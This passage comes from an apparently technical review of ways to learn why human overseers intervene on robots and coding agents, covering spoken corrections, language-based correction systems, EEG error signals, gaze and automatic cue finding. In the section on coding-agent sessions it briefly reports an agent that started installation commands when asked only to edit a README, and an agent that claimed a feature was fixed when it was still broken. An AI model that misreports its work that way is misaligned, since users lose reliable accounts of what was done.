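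One result weakly suggests that the reasons carried information. Drivers who intervened more often in situations that the system should handle were less satisfied with it (a correlation of −0.53). The correlation for interventions in situations outside its scope was weaker and not statistically significant (−0.32). With only 17 drivers, the difference between these two correlations could easily be due to chance.

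### Speaking competes with watching

Talking takes attention that an overseer needs for the robot. Ericsson and Simon found that people under heavy mental load tend to stop talking or leave things out, so a running commentary is likely to stop or have gaps just when the overseer needs to intervene. Consistent with this, the study of acoustic patterns found that teachers talked less densely while guiding a robot by hand than while demonstrating the task themselves.

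The usual reply is to ask people to speak just after they act. According to Ericsson and Simon, a person can still report much of what they were attending to if asked immediately. But they have to answer before they turn to something else, because other mental work can wipe short-term memory within seconds, and storing a new item in long-term memory takes 8 to 10 seconds.

Unfortunately, the seconds after a takeover may also be the most dangerous. Electrek's *Tesla now forces drivers to give feedback when intervening on 'Full Self-Driving'* describes this problem in a system Tesla introduced in spring 2026. When a driver takes over from the driver-assistance software, a prompt stays on the screen until they choose "Preference", "Discomfort", "Navigation" or "Critical", or record a voice note. Voice notes had been optional since 2023. Several owners objected that the prompt appears when they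 should be watching the road. Some drivers tap an option at random, and double-tapping the microphone button clears the prompt by sending an empty note.

The four options would do little to identify a cue even if every driver chose carefully. "Critical" could describe a pedestrian the cameras captured or a siren the driver heard. Ericsson and Simon also warn that fixed answers can hide guesswork, because a person can pick one without remembering the event.

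Schwager and colleagues used a better order, in which drivers handed control back before they spoke, but the drivers still had to steer while recording the note. An overseer in a warehouse could keep the robot stopped until they finished recording, though this would cause a short delay.

### A protocol for overseers

In a workable protocol for the warehouse, the overseer might wear a microphone during the task and add a short note after each stop. They may talk at any time but do not have to. If they shout "horn!" while pressing the stop button, the microphone records it. The microphone may also pick up the horn itself, which would let engineers check the overseer's account.

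As soon as the scene is safe, a tone prompts the overseer to record a note of about ten seconds. The first question should be open: "What did you notice just before you stopped it?" A question like "Was it the sign?" suggests an answer, and Ericsson and Simon consider a free report stronger evidence than a yes to it. The question should also be about this particular stop, because asking overseers at the end of the shift what they usually stop robots for would invite them to theorise about their own behaviour.

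The second question for the overseer is what the robot should have done instead. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) recommends recording both the trigger of a takeover and the purpose of the correction, because pulling a robot back from danger teaches it something different from showing it how to finish a task. "Why did you stop it?" can come last, and engineers should store the answer separately as an explanation and accept "I don't know".

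Asking overseers to rate their confidence may affect them. Double and Birney report an experiment in which giving these ratings improved the reasoning scores of self-confident people and lowered the scores of people with little self-confidence.

Someone then has to match the speech to the robot's log. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HEIR*, recorded people's speech, gaze and first-person video while they asked a household robot for help, with a human operator controlling the robot. The speech consists of requests rather than reasons for interventions, but the alignment problem is the same. The researchers showed a stopwatch to both the person's camera and the robot's camera at the start and end of each session. If these readings fall at h₁ and h₂ in the human recording and at r₁ and r₂ in the robot's, a remark at time h belongs at

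r = r₁ + (h − h₁) × (r₂ − r₁) / (h₂ − h₁).

Without this correction, the recordings drifted apart by about 4 seconds in 10 minutes. At that rate, a note would be off by 1.7 minutes after a little over four hours. In the Porsche study, an error that large would often have attached the note to the wrong takeover.

The corrected time shows when the overseer spoke, not when the cue appeared. The note should therefore be linked to the intervention it describes, as in the Porsche study, and an annotator can search the preceding seconds for the cue. The annotator should also record whether the robot could have sensed the cue. Annotators for *HEIR* similarly marked whether the object a person wanted was visible to the robot at the time of the request.

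Words may still be too vague without a record of what the speaker saw. When Zhang and Wang's team gave a vision-language model only the text of the requests, it got object locations right 20% of the time. Accuracy rose to 55% with the robot's camera view, 71% when they added the person's view, and 78% when they also marked where the person was looking. An overseer who says "that one's leaning" is being vague in the same way, and a gaze recording could show which stack they meant.

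## Corrections in words as training data

An overseer's words can themselves serve as training data. Two robot systems from 2024 established the usual method. Both divide the controller into a high level, which picks a short phrase such as "pick up the bag", and a low level, which turns the phrase and the camera images into movement. An overseer who disagrees with the robot's choice replaces the phrase with a better one.

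Shi, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Yell At Your Robot*, used a two-armed robot that packed bags, made trail mix and cleaned plates. Its high level picks a new instruction every four seconds. If the overseer says "stop" and then "move a bit to the left", the spoken phrase goes straight to the low level. The system stores the phrase with the camera images, including those from the two seconds before the interruption to allow for reaction time. Engineers then retrain only the high level, by minimising

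−log π_H(phrase | recent images)

over the original data and the corrections together. This is still behaviour cloning, with a phrase in place of a movement, so causal confusion is still possible.

Live corrections raised the success rate by 15 to 50 percentage points, depending on the task and stage. After retraining, the robot kept gains of 15 to 45 points without help. It also began to correct itself, for example by choosing "open the gripper wider" before retrying a grasp.

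In *RT-H* (Belkhale, Ding and colleagues, 2024), the phrases describe single movements, such as "move arm forward", and the overseer types them or presses a hot key. Belkhale and colleagues collected 30 successfully corrected episodes for each of eight tasks and used them to retrain the robot's choice of phrase. The robot's average success rate rose from about 40% to about 63%. Another robot, trained on the same number of episodes in which a person had steered the arm directly, fell from 25% to 13%. Belkhale and colleagues suspect that the steered movements were too different from what the robot already knew, whereas a phrase only makes it choose among familiar movements. If so, the phrases helped because they were easy to learn from, not because they revealed the overseer's reasons.

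### OopsieRecover

Bahety and colleagues' system, OopsieRecover, keeps a fuller record. A person watches a vision-language-action model control a robot, takes over when something goes wrong, and later hands control back. The system saves:

- a fixed number of steps from just before the takeover
- the steps under human control
- the same number of steps after the handover, if the episode continues
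- a description of the correction in the person's own words
- a correction type, which groups it with others that have the same purpose

From the description, the images and the paths of the relevant objects, a vision-language model writes a rule in computer code that gives a cost:

C = C_gate × (C_correction + λ · C_task)

C_gate is 1 when the correction applies and 0 when it does not. C_correction measures the fault, such as how far a mug is tilting. C_task keeps the robot working on its task, and λ sets its weight. The system calculates all of these from the positions of points on the objects, which it finds with a depth camera.

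Next, the system checks the rule against the recordings by computing the score C_gate × C_correction. To pass, the rule must have a higher average score before the takeover than during the human's correction or after the handover. A wrong rule can still pass, such as one about speed when the real problem was a mug's tilt, but further corrections of the same type can expose it if they differ in the right way.

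The score must also exceed a threshold at some point before the takeover. This second check is easy to pass because the threshold is the lowest score from those same steps while the gate was open. If a rule fails either check, the vision-language model revises it. After a set number of failed revisions, the system uses the last version anyway.

The robot's model never changes. In a new scene, the vision-language model finds the same objects. When the score exceeds the threshold, the system samples several possible movements from the robot's model, predicts where each would take the objects, and chooses the one with the lowest cost.

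Bahety and colleagues tested this on three simulated kitchen tasks, with five to eight corrections for each. Retraining the robot's model on the same takeovers helped when the scene was identical to the one in the recording, but not when the objects or the kitchen changed. OopsieRecover did best in both harder conditions. On one task, setting a mug under a coffee machine, it reached 84% success after eight corrections, while retraining reached 28%. Retraining had the same number of corrections according to the paper's text, but three times as many according to a figure caption. On a real robot, with three to six corrections per task, OopsieRecover completed 61.0% of the stages on average, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method.

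The retrained model lacked the descriptions but also learned in a different way, so these results do not show how much the words contributed. Bahety and colleagues do not report a version of OopsieRecover that uses only the takeovers.

### Stating the behaviour or stating the cue

Bahety and colleagues ask for a description of the cause of the correction, yet their examples mostly describe what the robot should do, such as "keep the mug upright when placing it on the plate". A correction like "move left" states the desired behaviour, so a robot can act on it immediately, but it doesn't specify when to move left again. "The cup is wet" states the cue instead, which lets the robot predict when the problem will recur but leaves open whether it should grip harder, dry the cup or put it down.

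An experiment by Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues in *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (2026) shows what can go wrong when a system stores only the behaviour. They watched a robot fail and wrote one sentence, such as "move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". A language model converted the sentence into a brief push, which the system added to the robot's own movements in later attempts. On a real robot arm whose base they had moved, this raised success at picking up and placing familiar objects from 10 out of 30 trials to 30 out of 30 in each of two conditions.

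It worked less well on a simulated microwave task that the robot already completed in 41 of 50 attempts. Applying the push every time fixed five of the nine failures but made eight of the 41 successes fail. The sentence specified when to push during an attempt, but not which attempts needed a push.

Here is how the systems compare:

| Source | What the person says | Example | What it states |
|---|---|---|---|
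| Shi and colleagues | An instruction during the task | "use the sponge to open the bag wider" | Behaviour |
| Belkhale and colleagues | A movement | "move arm left" | Behaviour |
| Kwon and colleagues | A sentence after a failure | "move down more in 1 to 2 seconds" | Behaviour and its timing |
| Abi Nader and colleagues | A remark while steering | "Steer clear of the cone" | Behaviour and an object |
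| Bahety and colleagues | A description of a takeover | "avoid colliding with the steam handle" | Behaviour and an object |

None of these examples simply states a cue. Naming a cone or a handle comes close, if the person reacted to that object. *OopsieRecover* would have trouble with a cue such as "the cup is wet", because its rules do not explicitly represent contact forces or physical properties that the robot cannot observe.

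Another approach is to turn corrections into reusable programs. In *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026), a coding agent writes the robot's program, revises it in response to a supervisor's comments, and saves what it learns in a library of skills. The robot needed less human help as it moved on to new tasks. A program can contain an explicit condition, such as "if the cup is wet", but the robot still needs a way to check it.

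### Inferring the cue from the phrase

Perhaps a model could work out the cue from the stated behaviour. Bayes' rule shows when this is possible:

P(cue | phrase, log) ∝ P(phrase | cue, log) × P(cue | log)

A phrase helps identify the cue behind a correction only if some cues make it more likely than others do. If an overseer in the warehouse would shout "stop!" equally readily for a forklift horn and for a person stepping out, the model can't tell from the shout which of the two prompted it, and must still guess from the log. "Wait for the forklift" is much more informative, because few other cues would lead someone to say it.

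Models can make useful inferences when the cue is visible. Bahety and colleagues gave their system a single correction with the description "avoid colliding with the steam handle", from which it had to infer when the robot was getting too close. They then deliberately drove the robot towards the handle in ten new scenes, and the system detected the danger and prevented the collision every time. All ten trials involved the same danger, so they do not show how often the system would react when nothing was wrong.

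In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) tried something similar with coding agents, which write and edit software on a user's instructions. They used language models to infer from recorded sessions what each user wanted, how the user judged the work, and what prompted each request. A simulated user then responded to new agents based on these inferences.

Kim and colleagues tested 89 sessions with two versions of an agent, one that repeated the actions the real user had objected to and one that avoided them. If the inferred reasons were right, the second agent should have done better, because the simulated user would have less to object to. It won in 52 sessions, lost in 23 and tied in the rest, a win rate of 66.3% with ties counted as half. With three other kinds of simulated user, its win rates were between 50.6% and 55.6%, not significantly better than chance.

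So the inferred reasons contained some real information, but in 52% of the replays the simulated user asked for extra work that the real user had never requested. The test compares outcomes, not reasons, so it cannot show whether a particular inferred reason was the true one. It also relies on the recording, so the model would have to guess at any cue the recording missed.

Kwon and colleagues attempted a different inference by asking a vision-language model, GPT-5 mini, to watch videos of the failures and write the kind of correction a person had written. None of its corrections rescued a failed attempt, even after ten tries. They conclude that the person contributed a sense of how far the robot had missed and when. However, the model was small, the prompt was simple, and the task was to judge distances and times, so the result is weak evidence about whether a stronger model could infer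 a cue.

### The same corrections with and without words

An ideal experiment would train two agents on identical corrections and give only one of them the overseers' reasons. Dai, Lee and colleagues (2024) came fairly close in *RACER*. They took successful demonstrations, disturbed the robot's movements at important moments, and recorded how it got back on course. The language model GPT-4 Turbo then described each step. A full description covered what had gone wrong, how to move, and what should happen next. For example, GPT-4 Turbo might write that the robot had moved too far right and should move slightly left.

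They compared four versions on a real robot, with 40 trials each:

| Language in training and use | Successes out of 40 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Task goal only | 10 | 25% |
| Short instructions, such as "move left" | 13 | 32.5% |
| Full descriptions without the analysis of failures | 25 | 62.5% |
| Full descriptions | 29 | 72.5% |

Most of the improvement came from describing the movement and its expected result in more detail. Adding the analysis of failures gained only four more successes, which could easily be chance. That analysis also differs somewhat from what an overseer would supply, because it describes an error that Dai and colleagues knew about from having caused it, rather than something a person noticed.

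The simulations in *QuickLAP* also compared corrections with and without words. In these, a simulated person steered a robot arm or a car away from obstacles while making remarks such as "Be careful" or "Avoid the obstacle". One version of the learner ignored the remarks. Another used them only to decide which features the correction was about, such as the distance to a cone or to a puddle. The full version also estimated how much the person's preferences differed from the robot's current estimate. The table gives the error in the learned preferences, where lower is better:

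| What the learner used | Robot arm | Car near a cone and a puddle |
|---|---|---|
| The physical correction alone | 0.102 | 0.594 |
| The correction, plus which features mattered | 0.100 | 0.303 |
| The correction, plus which features mattered and how much | 0.044 | 0.076 |

Knowing which features mattered, the closest thing here to knowing the cue, halved the error for the car but made almost no difference for the arm. Abi Nader and colleagues also gave the learner a short list of possible features in advance, so it could not discover that the person was reacting to something not on the list.

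*QuickLAP* found a similar benefit in a simulated car, which learned more accurately from 15 non-expert drivers when it used their words as well as their steering. The drivers gave new corrections for each method, though, so the methods were not compared on identical corrections. Neither *RACER* nor *QuickLAP* tested whether words would stop the learner from relying on a deliberately planted false feature.

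### What users of coding agents type

Users of coding agents already give their corrections in writing, so their sessions should be a good source of stated reasons. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from software developers who had agreed to share them. In the sessions with Claude Code, a popular agent, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and objected to its finished work in 45.7%.

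Baumann and colleagues used a language model to sort these later objections into three types, which differ in how much they reveal:

- **Failure reports** say that something is broken, so they often state the cue.
- **Corrections** supply missing information or redirect the agent. In one example, the user pointed out a data field that the agent had overlooked.
- **Rejections** undo or refuse the agent's work, and need not give a reason.

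They did not sort the messages that users typed when interrupting the agent. In the one interruption they describe in detail, the user had asked for a change to a README file (a project's introductory document), but the agent started running installation commands. The user stopped it and repeated the original request word for word. The message added no new information, although anyone reading the log could see the problem.

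The timing of interruptions can also suggest why users intervened. The command that an agent uses to present a finished plan made up 0.1% of all its commands, but 14.7% of the last commands before an interruption. Many users seem to have stopped the agent because they read the plan and disliked it.

A correction does not always mean the agent made a mistake. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites an earlier analysis of 11,579 sessions in which developers rarely specified a task fully at the start and instead refined their requests as they went. A learner that treated every new request as a complaint about the previous step would often be wrong.

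Even records of written sessions can omit the evidence behind a correction. In one of Baumann and colleagues' examples, the agent reported that it had fixed a feature, and the user replied with a screenshot showing that it was still broken. The dataset leaves out attached images, so a model trained on it would get the complaint without the screenshot.

### Vague, wrong and missing phrases

Abi Nader and colleagues handle vague remarks by giving them less weight. For each feature, their system updates its estimate of how much the person cares about it:

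new weight = old weight + (σ² · ΔΦ + μ) / (Λσ² + 1)

ΔΦ is how much the person's steering changed the feature, and μ is the change in weight that a language model infers from the remark. σ² is the uncertainty of that inference, and Λ is how strongly the system keeps the weight near its old value. When the remark is vague, σ² is large and the update is close to ΔΦ/Λ, so the system learns mainly from the steering. A specific remark brings σ² close to zero and the update close to μ, so the system learns mainly from the words.

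This worked reasonably well with real people. One participant said "coin" instead of "cone", and the system interpreted the word correctly because there was a cone in the scene and no coin. Another said "stay away" while accidentally steering towards the obstacle, and the words partly offset the mistake. But the system's confidence depends on how specific a remark is, not on whether it is true. If someone swerved to avoid a puddle but sincerely said they were avoiding the cones, their clear explanation could teach the system the wrong preference.

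People also describe movements inaccurately. When Belkhale and colleagues had people label recordings of the robot, the labelers often misjudged its direction because of the camera angle, or marked the switch between movements at the wrong time. The team therefore generated the original labels automatically from the robot's own record of its movements. Even accurate phrases can make a robot perform worse if one is too common. After training on the corrections, the robot got worse at putting a packet of oatmeal in a bowl. It would grasp the packet and then keep choosing "close gripper", probably because that phrase appeared too often in the corrections.

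People under heavy mental load often say nothing. A system like *QuickLAP* can still learn from a silent overseer's physical correction, but Shi and colleagues' robot learns only from spoken corrections.

In OopsieRecover, a correction filed under the wrong type could affect every correction of that type, because they all share one threshold. Suppose the smallest tilt of a mug before any of five takeovers was 20 degrees, so the threshold is 20. Someone then files a sixth takeover under "keep the mug upright", although the mug was tilted by only 3 degrees and the real reason for the takeover was a noise from the gripper. The threshold falls to 3 degrees, and the robot starts correcting mugs that are almost upright.

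## The case for reading brain and body signals

An overseer who is too busy to speak may still react to a robot's mistake in ways that sensors can record. The brain responds within a few hundred milliseconds, sometimes before the person presses a button and usually before they put a reason into words. It can also respond when no intervention follows. Suppose an overseer notices that a robot is gripping a mug badly but decides that stopping it isn't worth the effort. The log would be blank, just as it would if the overseer had noticed nothing, but a brain recording might distinguish the two cases.

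Some reactions are also hard to describe. Kim, Kirchner and colleagues (2017) point out in *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning* that people can find a robot's behaviour strange without being able to say why. An involuntary signal might register that unease, and the person can't have made it up afterwards.

### Error-related potentials

Researchers most often use the error-related potential, a brain signal that appears after a person makes or sees an error. They measure it with electroencephalography (EEG), in which electrodes on the scalp pick up small changes in voltage.

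When people make a mistake in a quick-choice task, the voltage near the front and centre of the scalp dips about 80 milliseconds later. A positive wave follows 200 to 500 milliseconds after the mistake and seems to reflect awareness of the error. When people watch someone else make a mistake, which is closer to an overseer's situation, the dip comes after about 250 milliseconds.

These figures are only a rough guide. Xavier Fidêncio, Klaes and Iossifidis reviewed the field in *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces* (2022) and could not settle on a standard set of peaks for each type of error, because even similar experiments had reported different ones. In two small studies of people watching robots, for example, the response was a positive peak at 300 milliseconds and a negative one at 400.

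Researchers usually find these shapes by averaging many trials. Explaining one intervention requires finding the response in a single trial, where blinks, muscle activity and other brain activity can obscure it.

### The Baxter experiment

In *Correcting Robot Mistakes in Real Time Using EEG Signals* (2017), Salazar-Gomez, DelPreto and colleagues used single-trial detection to correct a Baxter robot. Participants sat half a metre from the robot, and a light showed them which of two targets was correct. The robot chose a target at random, with a 70% chance of being right, and moved its arm sideways to show its choice. If the system detected an error-related potential, the robot switched to the other target.

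A switch under the arm marked the instant it began to move. The system then recorded 800 milliseconds of EEG from 48 electrodes, filtered the signal, and subtracted the average across electrodes to remove shared noise. It kept the nine electrodes nearest the centre of the scalp. Next, it measured how closely the recording resembled the participant's average responses to correct and incorrect choices, and combined this with other features into a single score. A score above a threshold counted as an error. Salazar-Gomez and colleagues chose the threshold that minimised

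cost = √[ 0.7 (1 − sensitivity)² + 0.3 (1 − specificity)² ].

Sensitivity is the share of errors the system catches, and specificity is the share of correct choices it leaves alone. Sensitivity has the larger weight because a missed error could injure someone.

Twelve people took part, but only five controlled the robot, and the results leave out one of those five, who had been in a meditative state. When the researchers later reanalysed these recordings with more training data than the live system had, they detected errors with 64.2% accuracy, which was better than both the live system and the 56.5% expected by chance.

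When the robot misread a participant and went for the wrong target, the participant's brain produced a second reaction that was about twice as large as the first and easier to detect. Later analysis detected these second reactions with 74.0% accuracy overall, and 86.5% when the robot had abandoned a correct choice. An overseer might likewise react more strongly to a robot that ignores a correction than to its original mistake.

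Because the system needs 800 milliseconds of data, it may be no faster than an alert person with a stop button. The delay matters less for finding the cue that prompted a reaction, because engineers can analyse the recording later and mainly need to know when the reaction occurred.

Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy (2026) reviewed 13 studies in *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* and found that average detection accuracy ranged from 54% to 87.2%. All the studies took place in laboratories, and in most, the researchers programmed the robot to make mistakes in 20% to 35% of trials.

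### Brain signals as a reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to prefer actions that earn more reward. *Teaching brain-machine interfaces as an alternative paradigm to neuroprosthetics control* (Iturrate, Chavarriaga and colleagues, 2015) used brain responses to set that reward. Twelve participants watched a cursor, a simulated robot arm and a real one try to reach a target that only the participant knew. The device lost reward when the system detected an error-related potential, a brain response to seeing a mistake, and gained reward otherwise.

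After about 25 minutes of calibration, the system classified roughly 73% of responses correctly. The devices reached about 12 targets in every 100 moves, compared with about two for random movement. Kim, Kirchner and colleagues used the same kind of reward to teach a robot what people's hand gestures meant. Their detector was about 90% accurate, measured as balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on errors and on correct actions).

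Reinforcement learning can work with a mediocre detector because errors in the reward partly cancel out over many repetitions, but an engineer trying to explain a single stop doesn't have those repetitions.

### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Perhaps the strongest recent result comes from a driving simulator study, *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (Zhuang, Chang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 32 people and kept data from 20, excluding the rest for motion sickness or insufficient engagement. In one task, participants followed a car that braked without warning. The researchers measured the P3, a positive wave that peaks 300 to 500 milliseconds after a surprising event and is not specific to errors.

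They then trained a network to predict from road images whether a strong P3 would follow. It was right 82% of the time, on data where guessing would give about 50%. Finally, they trained a driving agent by reinforcement learning and subtracted the predicted response from its reward, so that it learned to avoid situations likely to provoke a strong P3. This meant nobody had to wear electrodes while the agent was learning or driving.

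The driving score below combines distance covered with a penalty for collisions, and its maximum is 100:

| Training method | Emergency braking | Left turn |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 16 | 45 |
| With a reward learned from people's preferences between video clips | 66 | 49 |
| With predicted brain responses | 79 | 57 |

Each score is an average of five training runs whose results varied a lot, so the advantage over preferences is uncertain. None of the comparison methods used a simple visual warning of sudden braking, which might have helped as much as the brain data. The prediction network takes only images as input, so it could not predict a reaction to a horn.

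They also found that the brain response was much stronger when participants had to brake themselves than when a computer controlled the pedals. An overseer who mostly watches may therefore produce a weaker signal, especially on a long shift. Achanccaray and colleagues describe one experiment in which boredom reduced error-related potentials and another in which a heavy mental workload reduced them.

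Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, trained a simulated robot arm to move an object past obstacles. They used the reward

r = r_task + α (0.5 − p),

where r_task rewards success and penalises collisions, p is the estimated probability that the person perceived an error, and α is the weight on the brain signal. The arm succeeded 22% of the time without brain feedback and 37% with α at 0.3, but only 14% with α at 0.5. In a related thesis, Kim (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, reports late-training success rates of 0% without brain feedback, 39% with it, and 54% with a detailed reward that an engineer had designed by hand.

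However, both studies replayed EEG from an existing dataset of 12 people who had watched another robot, so nobody watched either arm learn. Kim, Shin and Jang do not explain how they chose which recorded response to replay after each movement. If they used the simulator to determine which movements were wrong, the brain data mainly added realistic noise to feedback they already had.

Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026), in *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, avoided this problem by using recordings paired with the robot movements that participants had seen or controlled. The recordings came from 21 people and used functional near-infrared spectroscopy, which tracks blood flow in the brain with light. The simulated robot learned faster when the brain signal adjusted its estimates of how good each action was, but adding the signal to the reward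 made little or no difference.

The benefit shrank as the researchers added random errors to the decoded signal, which suggests that the signal was responsible. But they had trained their decoder to recognise when the robot's action was close to optimal, not when the participant thought it was, so it could misread an overseer with different preferences. Because blood flow changes slowly, the system used four-second windows, making it much less useful than EEG for finding the moment of a reaction.

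### Faces, pupils, skin and heart

A camera is less intrusive than an EEG cap. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained a network on the faces of people watching an agent perform badly, then used live facial reactions to improve the agent.

Reading faces in ordinary surroundings is harder. *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (Parreira, Spitale and colleagues, 2026) used webcams to record 45 people watching videos of robots and humans, most of which showed failures. The organisers' baseline model distinguished failures from ordinary scenes with a balanced accuracy of 50.4%, where chance is 50%. Another 29 people watched videos that stopped before the outcome and predicted whether things would end well. A second model scored 0.564 at inferring these predictions from their faces, where chance is 0.5. Three teams entered the challenge,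 and each beat the baseline on at least one task.

A failure may also provoke no reaction. *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge* (2025) uses about 16 hours of conversations with robots and voice assistants, which contain 414 errors from the system's perspective but only 224 from the user's.

Achanccaray and colleagues list heart, skin and muscle signals as other possible sources, which researchers have used to assess stress and emotion. Heart rate and skin conductance can show that someone is alarmed, but they take seconds to change and also respond to exertion. Many eye trackers already record pupil size, but it also changes with the light. Employers would also face legal limits on inferring workers' emotions.

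### False alarms when errors are rare

Laboratory robots make frequent mistakes because researchers need examples, but a robot that is ready for a warehouse should make few. This changes what an alarm from the detector means. If a fraction e of steps are errors, and the detector catches a fraction d of them and raises a false alarm on a fraction f of the other steps, then

share of alarms that are real = e·d / [ e·d + (1 − e)·f ].

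Suppose the detector catches 80% of errors and has a false-alarm rate of 10%. Over 1,000 steps, the results are:

| Steps that are errors | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 240 | 70 | 77% |
| 5% | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 1% | 8 | 99 | 7% |

Lopes-Dias, Sburlea and Müller-Putz (2019), in *Online asynchronous decoding of error-related potentials*, had 15 people steer a robot arm that stopped unexpectedly in 30% of trials. Their detector, which ran continuously, had a true positive rate of 70% and a true negative rate of 86.8%. At those rates, about 69% of alarms would be real if 30% of trials had errors, but only 22% if 5% did.

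A detector can have high overall accuracy and still miss error responses. In *Online Adaptation of a c-VEP Brain-Computer Interface(BCI)*, the detector was 97.74% accurate for one participant but caught none of that person's error responses.

Engineers could keep only the alarms that came just before an intervention, since an intervention is independent evidence that something happened. But this would discard the cases where the overseer noticed a problem and did nothing, which are a large part of the reason for recording brain signals.

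### When, but not what

Even a perfect detector would show only that something had seemed wrong to the overseer, and when. The overseer's brain response may look the same whether a robot drives on after a forklift horn or drives towards a person.

Attempts to get more detail have had mixed results. Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues describe an experiment with two participants in which a classifier could tell whether a robot had missed to the left or the right, though not why it had missed. The classifier did somewhat worse at telling large errors from small ones, and a later study with four participants could not distinguish them at all.

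One solution is to ask the person for the information that the brain signal doesn't provide. Achanccaray and colleagues describe a system in which a detected brain response prompted the overseer to correct a robot's choice with a hand gesture, which muscle sensors picked up. The robot ended up at the correct target 97.3% of the time, although the brain detector was only about 54% accurate, so the gestures were probably responsible for most of the success. However, a gesture shows what the overseer wanted the robot to do, not which cue led them to intervene.

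Advocates can reply that the timing of a brain response helps engineers find what the overseer noticed. If an overseer's brain responds 300 milliseconds after they notice something, engineers can concentrate on the moments just before the response instead of the whole lead-up to a stop. The estimate won't be exact, because people may recognise a mistake only once a movement is nearly over.

An eye tracker could then show what the person was looking at during those moments. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes something similar for AI models that produce text, using gaze to match brain signals to successive parts of the output. Zhuang and colleagues have already combined gaze and brain signals more simply, by discarding trials in which drivers weren't looking at the car ahead. They also note that EEG can detect covert attention, which is attention to something the person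 isn't looking at.

However, eye movements can contaminate EEG. Iturrate and colleagues asked participants to move their eyes only during rest periods, which an overseer scanning a warehouse cannot do. Zhuang and colleagues instead used software to remove signals from the eyes and muscles.

If an overseer reacts to a sound, such as a horn, gaze may not help engineers identify it, but they could use the timing of the brain response to find which second of the overseer's microphone recording to check.

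## The case for finding the cue without recording the overseer

Eye trackers, voice notes and EEG caps all take equipment or effort, and their records can mislead. In *AutoFocus-IL*, Gong, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) argue that labelling images by hand is slow and prone to error, and that using gaze requires special hardware, careful experiments and a lot of tuning, partly because people also use peripheral vision, which is hard to model. All four researchers behind the gaze method GABRIL worked on *AutoFocus-IL*, so this criticism comes from people who had recorded gaze themselves.

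If the cue was visible, engineers may be able to find it without recording the overseer. They can ask a vision-language model which objects mattered, alter the images and see whether the agent's action changes, or model how people decide to intervene.

### Asking a model what matters

AutoFocus-IL uses a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, in place of human gaze. For each demonstration, the model processes 25 frames spread across the recording, then writes a summary of the task and a list of objects that might appear. The summary is necessary because an object's relevance depends on the task. A carrot matters if the robot has to pick it up, but not if the robot is dicing a tomato beside it. An object detector then finds the listed objects in every frame.

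Whenever an object enters or leaves the scene, the system gives the model the current frame, the human's action and the visible objects, and asks which of them were important for that action. It places a Gaussian on each chosen object and adds fainter, wider ones for the previous four frames. The result is a map g that resembles a gaze mask. Training minimises

L = L_BC + λ ‖ (1 − g) ⊙ ψ² ‖,

where ψ is the network's activity at each place in the image and ⊙ multiplies the two maps pixel by pixel. The extra term penalises activity away from the chosen objects, so if the model overlooks a pedestrian, training discourages the network from using the pedestrian at all.

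Gong and colleagues tested AutoFocus-IL on GABRIL's driving demonstrations. The driving score, which combines success, safety and efficiency, rose from 47.8 with behaviour cloning to 62.4 with AutoFocus-IL on familiar routes, and from 12.2 to 30.2 on new ones. They also drew icons on the images to show the car's previous action, a false clue much like the dashboard light. With the icons, AutoFocus-IL's scores fell to 44.7 and 26.8, but were still the highest of any method tested.

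It also outscored six methods that used the recorded gaze, by about two points on the original images. That lead may be due to chance, since the standard errors of its own scores were 3.9 and 2.8 points. The methods also use different losses, so the difference in scores can't be attributed only to using the model's choices instead of human gaze. Pani and colleagues have since compared the two more directly. Much of the benefit depended on including objects' earlier positions, which helps when the detector loses an object for a frame. Without them, the score on familiar routes was 49.8, barely better than behaviour cloning.

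With distracting objects in the background, a real robot arm lifted a carrot in one of ten attempts when trained with behaviour cloning and in seven of ten when trained with AutoFocus-IL.

One weakness is that the model estimates importance only when the set of visible objects changes. If a pedestrian who is already in view steps off the kerb, the system doesn't update the estimate, although this is just the sort of change that makes people intervene.

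A better model could fix that, but its answer would still be whatever usually explains an action. In the warehouse, it would get an image of a robot approaching a yellow sign, the action "stop", and a question about which objects mattered. The sign would be a reasonable but wrong answer.

### Changing the image and watching the action

Engineers can also look for the cue by removing objects from the scene. Li, Chan and Chen (2020), in *Who Make Drivers Stop?*, tried this on video of real driving. They trained a network to predict from about a second of video whether the driver would go or stop. When it predicted a stop, they removed each vehicle and pedestrian in turn, filled in the gap, and ran the network again. They took the cause to be the object whose removal most increased the network's confidence in "go".

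The table shows how often the chosen object matched the one people had marked as the cause. Each figure is an average over ten thresholds for how closely the two outlines had to overlap to count as a match.

| How the object was chosen | Crossing vehicle | Crossing pedestrian | Parked vehicle | Congestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 15.1% | 7.1% | 6.4% | 5.5% |
| Predicted driver gaze | 16.8% | 8.9% | 10.0% | 21.3% |
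| The network's own attention | 36.5% | 21.2% | 20.1% | 8.9% |
| Removal | 43.0% | 27.0% | 39.8% | 81.0% |

Li and colleagues had no gaze recordings from these drivers, so they used gaze predicted by a network trained on a different dataset. The predicted gaze did badly here, and it clustered around the point where the road disappears into the distance. They call human gaze "intrinsically noisy", but this result is weak evidence of what a recording of the actual driver would have shown.

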